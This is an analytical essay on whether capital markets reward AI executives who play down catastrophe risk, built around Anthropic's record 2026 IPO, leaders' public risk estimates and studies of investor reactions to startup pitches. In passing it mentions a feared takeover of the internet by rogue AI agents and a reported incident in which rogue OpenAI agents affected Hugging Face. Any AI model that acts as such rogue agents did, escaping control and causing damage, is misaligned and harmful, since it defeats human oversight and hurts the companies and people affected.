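# Whether capital markets reward AI leaders who downplay catastrophe risk

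## What AI leaders say about catastrophe, and who funds them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, spend enormous sums on chips and data centers and rely on outside investors for much of the money. Their leaders also publicly discuss whether the technology could cause mass deaths, drive humanity extinct or permanently escape human control. Catastrophe risk is the chance of any of those outcomes. Risk messaging is what a company's leaders say publicly about that chance, whatever they believe privately.

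On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, carried out the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, more than the $75 billion that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX had raised in June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Investors bought the shares anyway, perhaps because they didn't believe him, or because they believed him but saw no bearing on the share price. They might still have paid much more for the same company under a more optimistic chief executive, so the record sale doesn't show that his estimate had no effect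 on the price.

### How frontier developers raise money

A young AI company sells new shares privately in a funding round, at a price it agrees with the buyers. The buyers are venture capital firms, which specialize in young companies, and larger funds.

Cloud and chip companies also fund AI developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic; and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, has invested in several of its own customers. Some of this money comes back to the investors as orders for computing. A supplier can therefore profit from a developer whose shares don't rise in value, so the price it pays for those shares is weaker evidence of what it thinks they are worth.

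A listed company's share price moves throughout the trading day, but some AI laboratories have no share price of their own. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and Meta funds its AI work from the profits of its social networks. If investors dislike something the head of DeepMind says, their reaction can show up only in the share price of Google's parent company, where it is heavily diluted.

A valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from what investors pay for part of it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the shares closed the first day at $97.17, which put the company's market value at roughly $1.75 trillion. Dividing that value by the closing price gives about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered around a twentieth of the company.

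Investors compare companies of different sizes by their revenue multiple, which is valuation divided by yearly revenue. For fast-growing companies, they usually use run-rate revenue, the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. A company that sold $1 billion of services last month has a run rate of $12 billion, so at a valuation of $240 billion its multiple is 20. Multiples depend on expected growth and profit margins, so a high one does not by itself show that investors like what the chief executive says.

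### What the leaders have said

A convenient baseline is May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists the signatories by company. For Musk's xAI it lists two co-founders but not Musk, though he signed the institute's own letter that year asking for a pause in large AI experiments.

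Amodei's estimates of the risk from AI have risen. In July 2023 he guessed that things would go really well but put the risk of their going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", Fortune (2023) reported. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. In October 2024 he had published a long and mostly hopeful essay, partly to answer his reputation as a doomsayer. In January 2026 he wrote a 38-page warning, previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in which he doubted that social and political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring. On 12 September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down. He worried that within six to twelve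 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

Altman's public statements have varied more. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he urged the US Senate to require federal licenses and outside audits. By November of that year he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "it's going to be great". *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, traced this change. In his September 2024 essay, the only specific downside he named was upheaval in the labor market. In May 2025 he told Congress that making companies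 seek government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Within hours of Amodei's essay in September 2026, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

Hassabis has been more consistent. He said in October 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 he compared the technology to nuclear energy, useful but potentially "terribly destructive". He too backed a slower pace in September 2026, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). His superiors at Google have been less consistent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. On a podcast the same year, he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but described himself as an optimist.

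Musk has been warning about AI the longest. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, and in 2024 put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%. He endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026 with the words "Dario is right". Berkowitz pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is a major customer for Musk's data-center capacity.

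Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the bluntest of the leaders who have mostly stressed AI's benefits. He told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In a CBS interview in September 2026, he said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, called his customers' warnings irresponsible and suspected "ulterior reasons" behind them (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). He also called safety concerns legitimate and wanted more engineering effort spent on them. He had earlier said at a conference that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) interpreted the CBS remarks as a hardening of his position. That may overread them a little, since Huang could believe both that companies should pause or slow down if their work feels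 out of control and that the world will not end in 2030.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. In April 2024 he said, more cautiously, that the next year's models would come nowhere near existential risk. After Amodei's essay, he wrote that every laboratory already had the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace, and he distanced himself from any coordinated slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026).

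Satya Nadella of Microsoft no longer fits well with the other two. In June 2023 he said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals people at every kind of task, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the extinction statement. In September 2026 he answered Amodei by backing deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. A day or so later he told staff in a memo that companies should take as long as safety requires when the risks rise, because otherwise they would lose society's permission to operate, according to *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In October he called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI and said that those who deploy it should not simply trust model makers' assurances, according to *Microsoft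 CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Deccan Chronicle. Some of this is also salesmanship, since the same memo urged customers not to depend on any single model provider and recommended Foundry, Microsoft's own platform for running AI agents.

Amazon helped to fund Anthropic, though Amazon's leaders seem less worried about catastrophe than Anthropic's founder. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2024 that AI would bring astonishing benefits and didn't mention extinction.

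In December 2024, Obsolete argued that the founders had become more cheerful mainly because growth had brought new pressures from investors, lawyers and regulators, though it allowed that their views might have sincerely changed. That explanation fit the evidence then but fits less well now, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept growing and the heads of both still asked for a slowdown in September 2026. They did so in the same week that an Anthropic employee publicly resigned over safety, and soon after rogue OpenAI agents caused an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. These events may have influenced the two leaders more than shareholders did.

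The leaders' percentages aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Huang's zero is for the end of the world by 2030. Amodei's 25% has no date, and Musk's 10–20% is for AI that "goes bad", which could describe many outcomes.

### Odds, slowdowns and sacrifices

Commentators often use "warning" for three acts that should matter quite differently to an investor: stating a probability of disaster, calling on the whole industry to slow down, and bearing a cost oneself.

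Stating a probability of catastrophe does not directly cost the speaker money. Anthropic has the same customers and contracts the day after Amodei puts the chance at 25% as it had the day before. The estimate can still affect the share price indirectly, for example by alarming legislators or by persuading buyers that the technology must be very powerful, but an investor who thinks it is idle talk can ignore it.

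The financial effect of calling for an industry-wide slowdown depends on whether competitors also slow down. If they did, laboratories would presumably need fewer new chips than planned, so Nvidia's shareholders would have more to fear than Anthropic's. A leading developer might even gain, because companies tend to keep their relative positions when all of them slow down. Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting roughly this, writing that the essay made a case for concentrating technological and economic power with Anthropic. If nobody believes the slowdown will happen, the call matters about as much to shareholders as a stated probability of catastrophe.

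Accepting a commercial loss for safety is different because the company loses its own money. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months and that the delay hurt the company commercially. In 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said that February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns.

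Zuckerberg has never warned much about catastrophe, but he still said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, adding, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." An investor who cared only about near-term sales should have minded that delay more than speeches about extinction. However, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a product is late because of safety work or for some other reason, and the executives who describe these delays gain credit for restraint.

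AI leaders also combine these acts. In his September essay, Amodei asked everyone to slow down and committed only Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. If a share price moved afterward, the movement alone would not show which part of the essay investors were reacting to.

### The optimism premium

The optimism premium is a company's valuation under a leader who plays down catastrophe risk minus its valuation under one who warns about it, with the business otherwise the same. The premium is positive if playing down the risk raises the valuation, negative if warnings raise it, and close to zero if investors disregard the message.

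Anthropic ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion with Amodei in charge. We can't observe what the same company, with the same models, customers and staff, would have been worth under a chief executive who talked like Huang. If it would have closed at $2 trillion, the premium for talking like Huang would be $250 billion, but if it would have closed at $1.5 trillion, Amodei's warnings were worth $250 billion to shareholders. Anthropic's actual record would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true.

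Other companies are poor substitutes for a hypothetical twin of Anthropic that differs only in what its leaders say about catastrophe. Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion on the day of Anthropic's IPO, about twice as much as Anthropic, but it sells chips to nearly the whole industry, so Huang's greater optimism is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Few developers resemble Anthropic, and those that do differ from it in growth, ownership and products as well as in what their leaders say.

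It is hard to hold the business "otherwise the same", even hypothetically, because the message can change the business. A reputation for caution might help a company attract engineers and wary corporate customers, or it might make it lose a government contract. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or stay away. Strictly speaking, a lost contract is a change in the business, so it falls outside the premium. Shareholders may not care about the distinction, since their shares lose value either way, but it matters a great deal to the claim that investors punish the warnings themselves.

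Funding can also affect what leaders say about catastrophe. A leader whose company has plenty of money can be pessimistic with less risk to the business, while one who must close a funding round next month may be more optimistic. This alone could produce a correlation between high valuations and either optimistic or pessimistic talk.

Timing is another difficulty, because Amodei has been giving his odds in public since 2023. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 had had years to take them into account, and investors would learn nothing new from another similar interview. Those who found the odds intolerable could stay out. The remaining investors set the price, and if enough of them have money to spend, the others' absence may not affect it.

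No two companies are identical except for what their leaders say about catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on imperfect comparisons. They can compare the same company before and after its leader changes tone, compare similar companies whose leaders disagree, or track share prices in the hours after a surprising statement. Each method controls for some factors but not others.

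## The case that investors reward optimism

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so anything that delays those profits or makes them less certain lowers the price a buyer should offer. Investors who favor optimism think that talk of extinction does both. In their view, it prompts politicians to write rules, gives lawyers statements to use in lawsuits, and makes shareholders doubt that the chief executive will release the next model. They also expect a rival who plays down the risk to raise money more easily and spend it on chips.

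Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that investors discount future profits at 10% a year. Delaying all profits by a year would then cut a company's value by about 9%, or roughly $160 billion for Anthropic at its first-day value of $1.75 trillion. A warning that raised the chance of such a delay by five percentage points would cost shareholders about $8 billion, less than half a percent of the company's value. The loss would be larger if rivals took Anthropic's customers in the meantime. Even so, warnings would have to make long delays much more likely for this effect alone to change a valuation noticeably.

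### What investors have said

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has stated the preference for optimism most forcefully. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word attack on AI "doomers", which Gordon (2023) covered in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*. That October, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he complained of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and listed "existential risk" first among its names, ahead of "trust and safety" and "risk management". 404 Media reported his argument that impeding AI "is a form of murder" because AI could prevent many common causes of death. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called this a powerful argument that he had spoiled by adding a list of enemies.

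The firm still promotes these ideas. In January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which the two men discussed the essay as a challenge to the "prevailing pessimistic narrative around technology". Andreessen was writing about society, though, not about what his firm pays for shares. He would probably respond coolly to a founder who opened a meeting with the odds of extinction, but he might still invest if the company were very profitable, since his firm has to earn returns for its own backers.

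In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

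### Regulation

Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture is odd evidence that investors reward optimism. If Anthropic's warnings had captured regulators, the company would get the rules it wants and its shareholders would gain, while young companies that can't afford lawyers and compliance staff would lose. Venture capitalists own stakes in many of those young companies, so they can sincerely believe that Amodei's warnings cost them money even if the warnings make Anthropic more valuable.

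Rules that bind every frontier developer equally can't explain why investors would value one developer below another, since a company whose leader reassures the public has to obey them too. Warnings would lower the speaker's own valuation only if officials treated that company worse than its competitors.

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The company listed its open disputes with Washington, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, but expected to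 keep speaking out.

Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage doesn't show that investors thought retaliation likely. The Pentagon dispute is firmer evidence of political harm, but Anthropic got into it by refusing to allow certain uses of its models, not by estimating the chance of extinction. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter post, reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. That is a more direct loss, because a suspension stops sales at once. But officials could have ordered it because of what the models can do, regardless of what Amodei had said about them.

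### Lawsuits

The legal argument became prominent ten weeks before Anthropic's IPO. The researcher who resigned over safety that September had left a note putting the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. On the *All-In* podcast, Chamath Palihapitiya compared Anthropic to the cigarette maker Philip Morris, implying that it knew its product was deadly and planned to sell shares before disclosing this. Sacks argued that Anthropic would have to repudiate its own researchers or admit their fears, and that either would threaten the offering. Duprey (2026) reported both remarks in *Chamath Palihapitiya* and pointed to Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets IPO buyers sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission.

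Public warnings can hurt an AI developer in some lawsuits and help it in others. Someone harmed by an AI system would want to prove that the developer knew of the danger, and a chief executive's public estimate of the risk is evidence that it did. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) quotes a post by Senator Bernie Sanders that described California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI as one about "knowingly" building models without safeguards. Shareholders, however, usually sue over what a company concealed, so a company that has prominently warned them has a defense.

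The tobacco comparison is therefore a stronger argument against reassurance than Palihapitiya intended. Cigarette makers got into legal trouble largely because they publicly denied dangers that their own scientists had found. An AI executive who privately feared catastrophe and publicly dismissed it would resemble them more closely than Amodei does. Anthropic also disclosed the danger in its prospectus that October, which weakened the charge of concealment. A leader who has warned for years gains little legal protection by switching to optimism, because the old warnings are still on record and contradict the new statements.

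### Leaders who might slow down

Shareholders may also take the warnings literally. If Amodei believes what he says, he might hold back a product that would have earned billions. Direct Message News reported that at the opening bell on IPO day, he promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe.

Outside shareholders could not easily stop him. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Directors must weigh humanity's long-term benefit alongside investors' returns. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, suggested that this duty might lead some investors to discount the stock. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing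 raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's conduct gave investors reasons not to worry much about a slowdown. In June 2026 both companies published papers urging a global slowdown, and in the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed for IPOs, as Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down much on its own. He took its core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it.

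Sacks reached a similar but less sympathetic conclusion in October 2026. He called Amodei's slowdown essay virtue signaling and an alibi in case self-improving AI goes wrong, according to a Chinese translation in *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明* (历史的进城, 2026). An investor who agrees with him has no reason to fear that Anthropic will stop selling. Sacks can still consistently object that insincere warnings bring regulation, but he can't treat them as evidence that Amodei will sacrifice revenue.

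OpenAI is the better example of caution hindering fundraising. It put off its IPO as Altman joined the call for a slowdown (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*), and he called a listing "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Anthropic kept to its schedule, and people familiar with its plans had already told Primack (2026, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*) that it would probably list that year. Both chief executives had issued much the same warning, so the warning alone can't explain the difference. A company may also postpone a listing because of its finances or the state of the market.

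Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and that it was written to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic or its advisers may have believed that investors prefer reassurance. But prospectuses tend to sound alike whatever the company makes, so the tone could just be the lawyers' habit.

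### Choosing founders and outspending rivals

Investors who doubt the danger may also back founders who agree with them, even without considering the cost of regulation, because they think a founder who expects catastrophe has poor judgment.

Investors on the other side do the same. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, answered Sacks by calling Anthropic "one of the good guys". Greylock had invested in Anthropic, so Hoffman had a financial reason to defend it, but his support also shows that warnings don't put off every venture capitalist. If there are enough investors like him, founders who warn about catastrophe and founders who downplay it end up with different backers at similar valuations.

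Investors' views on catastrophe risk matter more in larger funding rounds. A startup that needs $2 million can approach dozens of firms and still raise the money if a third of them decline because they disagree with the founder about extinction. Few investors can lead a round of $30 billion. If several of them shared Andreessen's views, fewer investors would compete for the shares of a founder who warned about catastrophe, and the founder might have to accept a lower price. An IPO reduces that pressure by opening the sale to thousands of buyers.

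The last step in the advocates' argument is that a founder who reassures investors raises more money, buys more chips, trains a better model and then raises still more. Computing is expensive enough for this to matter. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion before the IPO, against $131 billion on hand. But if warnings modestly lowered such a company's valuation, it could still raise the same amount for chips by selling slightly more of itself. To raise another $100 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, it would have to sell 5.7% of itself. At a valuation 10% lower, it would have to sell 6.3%, leaving existing shareholders with a slightly smaller stake. Rivals that reassured investors could outspend it only if its warnings cut off a large part of its funding.

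### Evidence from startup pitches

Economists have studied more generally whether investors favor upbeat founders. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, collected 1,139 videos that startups recorded between 2010 and 2019 when applying to five American accelerators, which give very young companies a little money and training. Half the videos ran 68 seconds or less.

Software scored each team's choice of words, tone of voice, and, ten times a second, facial expressions. Hu and Ma combined the scores into one number, the Pitch Factor, which is high when a team comes across as positive and enthusiastic. To check it, they had people watch pairs of the videos and pick the more positive pitch. The pitch people picked also had the higher Pitch Factor about 89% of the time.

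The accelerators funded 8.5% of the teams. Teams whose pitches were one standard deviation more positive than average were about 3 percentage points more likely to be funded, an increase of 35%. The most positive fifth of pitches won funding 12.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the least positive fifth. The effect shrank only slightly when Hu and Ma accounted for founders' education and experience, so better credentials don't explain most of it.

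Among startups that had won funding, those with more positive pitches did worse afterward. A pitch one standard deviation more positive was associated with a 9-percentage-point lower chance of raising further venture capital and a 4-point lower chance of still having a working website. Hu and Ma's preferred explanation is that investors hold enthusiastic teams to a lower standard and so fund weaker companies. These comparisons cover fewer than 200 startups, and hardly any of them had time to become the great successes that earn venture capitalists most of their money.

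To find out why positive pitches attracted funding, Hu and Ma asked 102 management students at Yale to watch ten pitches each, decide which to fund and estimate each startup's chance of survival. The students wrongly expected startups with positive teams to survive more often. Hu and Ma attributed 82% of positivity's effect on the students' choices to such mistaken beliefs and the rest to a liking for positive pitches. Professional investors might make this mistake less often than students.

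Emotions other than cheerfulness can also attract funding. Washington State University's *Expressing variety of emotions earns entrepreneurs funding* (2021) reports on a study of nearly 500 videos on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Presenters who expressed a mix of happiness, anger and fear raised the most, and sadness was the only emotion that hurt fundraising. Kickstarter's backers typically want the product and don't receive shares, so their choices are weaker evidence about investors than those of the accelerators Hu and Ma studied.

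### From pitches to frontier developers

The Pitch Factor mostly measures how founders sound. It puts the most weight on how excited and how pleasant the voice is, and little weight on the words. A chief executive who described human extinction in a lively voice could therefore score higher than one who denied any danger in a bored voice.

Hu and Ma's separate results on word choice are more relevant to risk messaging. They counted the words in each pitch that a standard financial dictionary classes as positive or negative. A pitch with one standard deviation more negative words was 2.6 percentage points less likely to be funded, while positive words made no detectable difference. If that carried over to AI, warning of catastrophe would hurt, but reassurance would do no better than saying nothing. However, the dictionary was built for company reports, where negative words tend to concern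 losses and lawsuits. A founder who mentions them in a one-minute pitch may have a weaker business, whereas Amodei's warnings imply that his product will be extraordinarily powerful.

The study also contains no evidence about prices. Each accelerator offered the same amount, between $20,000 and $150,000, to every company it accepted in a given year, so enthusiasm could affect whether a team got money but not how much.

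Accelerators also know very little about most applicants, so a smile or an excited voice can matter a lot. Investors in a frontier developer can study its revenue, customers and contracts, and they have usually heard its leader speak for years. That should weaken the effect considerably. It may not eliminate it, because nobody can predict the profits of 2035 from this year's accounts, and investors have to rely on some impression of where the technology is going.

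### What the view predicts

If investors reward optimism, among developers with similar revenue, growth and margins, those whose leaders play down catastrophe risk should have higher revenue multiples. A developer whose leader turns from reassurance to warning should raise its next round at a lower multiple than its peers. Leaders could also be expected to soften their language before they raise money.

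If investors reward optimism, a surprising warning should lower the share price of the speaker's company more than the share prices of similar companies. The comparison is needed because a warning can frighten investors about the whole industry. When AI shares fell in September 2026, companies whose leaders had been reassuring could lose value too, and an industry-wide fall like that is not a penalty for the speaker.

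The size of the reaction would also help identify the mechanism, which matters because only a dislike of the message itself would count toward the optimism premium. Shareholders who fear that a leader will hold back products should react much more to an actual delay than to another estimate of extinction risk. If the concern is legal or political, the reaction should come around lawsuits and government decisions. If investors mainly choose founders who share their views, some funds should stay away from companies like Anthropic even when the price hardly changes.

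Costs that come from the danger itself are harder to separate. A Morningstar analyst interviewed for the firm's article *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expected failures of AI systems that act on their own to expose investors to legal liability, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust. A reassuring chief executive would face all of these after a serious accident. Investors who expect such accidents should therefore value a reckless optimist's company less too, and the optimism premium would have to come from investors who don't expect them.

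## The case that warnings help raise money

Critics of AI companies have often claimed that talk of catastrophe attracts money. Some think the warnings work as advertising, because a product said to be capable of ending the world sounds enormously powerful. Anthropic's management makes a different argument, that a company known for being careful wins customers and staff. Unlike the advertising effect, that reputation is hard to keep without taking precautions.

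### Danger as advertising

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* described Amodei's January 2026 essay as a "pitch deck", the set of slides a founder shows to investors. The magazine argued that calling AI the most consequential technology in history warns the public but is also what investors hope to hear. It also argued that Amodei's claim to be responsible sets Anthropic apart from its competitors, and that his worries about China make the next funding round feel patriotic.

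Altman made a similar accusation in April 2026 about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software. He called the company's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then charging $100 million for a shelter, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman competes with Anthropic, and his comparison is about customers rather than investors, though shareholders would presumably benefit from the revenue.

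In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argued that executives talk about extinction to distract politicians from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Cigarette makers used to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research, but he says AI executives respond by pointing to a bigger, more distant danger that only they can manage. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules seconds later, and within months pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

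If Kayser-Bril is right, warnings make AI companies more valuable by sparing them regulation. But Meta would benefit as much as Anthropic, so investors would have no reason to pay more for the company whose leader gives the warnings. His theory also conflicts with Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's warnings caused a frenzy of state regulation. Perhaps warnings had different effects in Brussels in 2023 and in American states two years later. But Anthropic endorsed California's AI law, which would be odd if its warnings were meant to prevent regulation.

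As advertising, a warning would raise a valuation only if it convinced investors that AI was more powerful than they had thought and that the company would therefore earn more. Suppose an investor gives Anthropic a 10% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and otherwise expects it to be worth $500 billion. The average is $1.45 trillion. If a warning persuades her that the chance is really 12%, the average rises by $190 billion. But if it also persuades her that there is a 10% chance of human extinction, she should subtract $164 billion, which is most of the gain. So the warning works best on investors who believe AI is that powerful but discount the risk of extinction. It could also work on an investor who reasons that extinction would wipe out all her other investments too.

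A chief executive can promise enormous power without mentioning danger, as Huang does. Mentioning danger might still make the promise more credible, because people tend to believe an admission more readily than a boast. That advantage should fade once investors suspect the admission is a sales technique, an accusation they have now heard many times.

The advertising argument would have good evidence if investors said they paid more because the technology sounded dangerous, or if prices rose after warnings but not after claims about AI that were just as bold but cheerful. The New Republic relies mostly on dates that coincide.

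### The January essay and the $30 billion round

Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026. Seventeen days later Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion, and The New Republic wrote that the timing was no coincidence.

The buyers had settled on a price before the essay appeared. On 7 January, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the Singaporean state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue planned to lead the round, at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money. Fintech News, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Anthropic had signed a term sheet, which sets out the main terms of a deal. The final valuation was $380 billion including the $30 billion of new money, so the buyers still valued the existing company at $350 billion. The price didn't change after the essay appeared, but this is fairly weak evidence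 against an effect, because the parties to a signed term sheet don't usually reopen the price.

The amount did grow. The day after the essay, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic would raise about $20 billion, twice its original target, and would lock in the first $10–15 billion as early as that day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026). Large funds rarely commit billions overnight because of an essay, so most of that demand probably existed already. The essay could have attracted some of the last $10 billion. But the final total also included part of the investment, up to $15 billion, that Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged in November. Investors also had another reason for enthusiasm, because run-rate revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had more than doubled since the start of the year, according to the company's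 announcement.

The investors had probably heard most of the essay's points before. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei was repeating concerns he had voiced for years, though sometimes in starker language and with shorter timelines.

Quartz also found the essay's timing suspicious because Anthropic released an update to Claude the same day. But Anthropic launched more than thirty products and features that January, about one a day, so almost any date would have matched. The same problem affects the funding round. The New Republic found a second match later in the year, when Axios covered the company's latest warning on the same day that the *Financial Times* reported Anthropic was seeking tens of billions more. Anthropic often issues warnings and raises money, so the dates will frequently fall close together even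 if neither affects the other.

### The companies that don't warn

Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, made the best objection to the advertising argument in December 2024. He reasoned that if frightening people about AI were good for business, the biggest technology companies should be doing it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, yet Musk was the only current head of a large one who had said explicitly that AI might cause extinction. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years under a chief executive who dismissed the idea. Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

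A defender of the advertising argument could reply that rich companies don't need the advertisement. Meta can pay for AI out of its profits, while a young laboratory has to persuade outsiders to fund years of losses. The defender could add that warnings may distinguish a company only when most of its competitors don't issue them. Both replies seem reasonable, but they greatly narrow the argument, to the claim that warnings help a few young developers.

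Altman's and Amodei's changes of tone give that smaller claim mixed support. Both men grew more cheerful as their companies came to need the publicity from warnings less. But they returned to loud warnings once the companies were far larger, although by then both companies had also filed for IPOs.

People who know the founders often answer the accusation by vouching for their sincerity. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that the founders' fear was usually "quite a genuine concern". The founders may well be sincere, but a sincere message can also be profitable. Kahn did not think Amodei insincere, but called his January essay a "novella-length marketing message" because the precautions Amodei believes humanity needs also distinguish Claude from its rivals. The New Republic doubted Amodei's sincerity because it considered his remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive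 taxes, too modest for someone who really expected AI to destabilize civilization within a year or two. He might, however, think that stronger measures have no chance of passing. Whatever he believes, the effect on a valuation depends on how investors interpret the warning.

### A reputation for care

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a Stanford interview introduced by McDowell (2026) that "it's actually really good for business to be safe". She explained that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and that none of them want Claude to invent facts or produce harmful answers. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, recorded in January 2026, she said that companies choose Claude because of the guardrails Anthropic adds to its models, and that competitors then add similar guardrails to compete.

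She welcomes the copying because it makes the whole industry safer. Shareholders have less reason to welcome it, because an advantage that competitors can copy is worth less.

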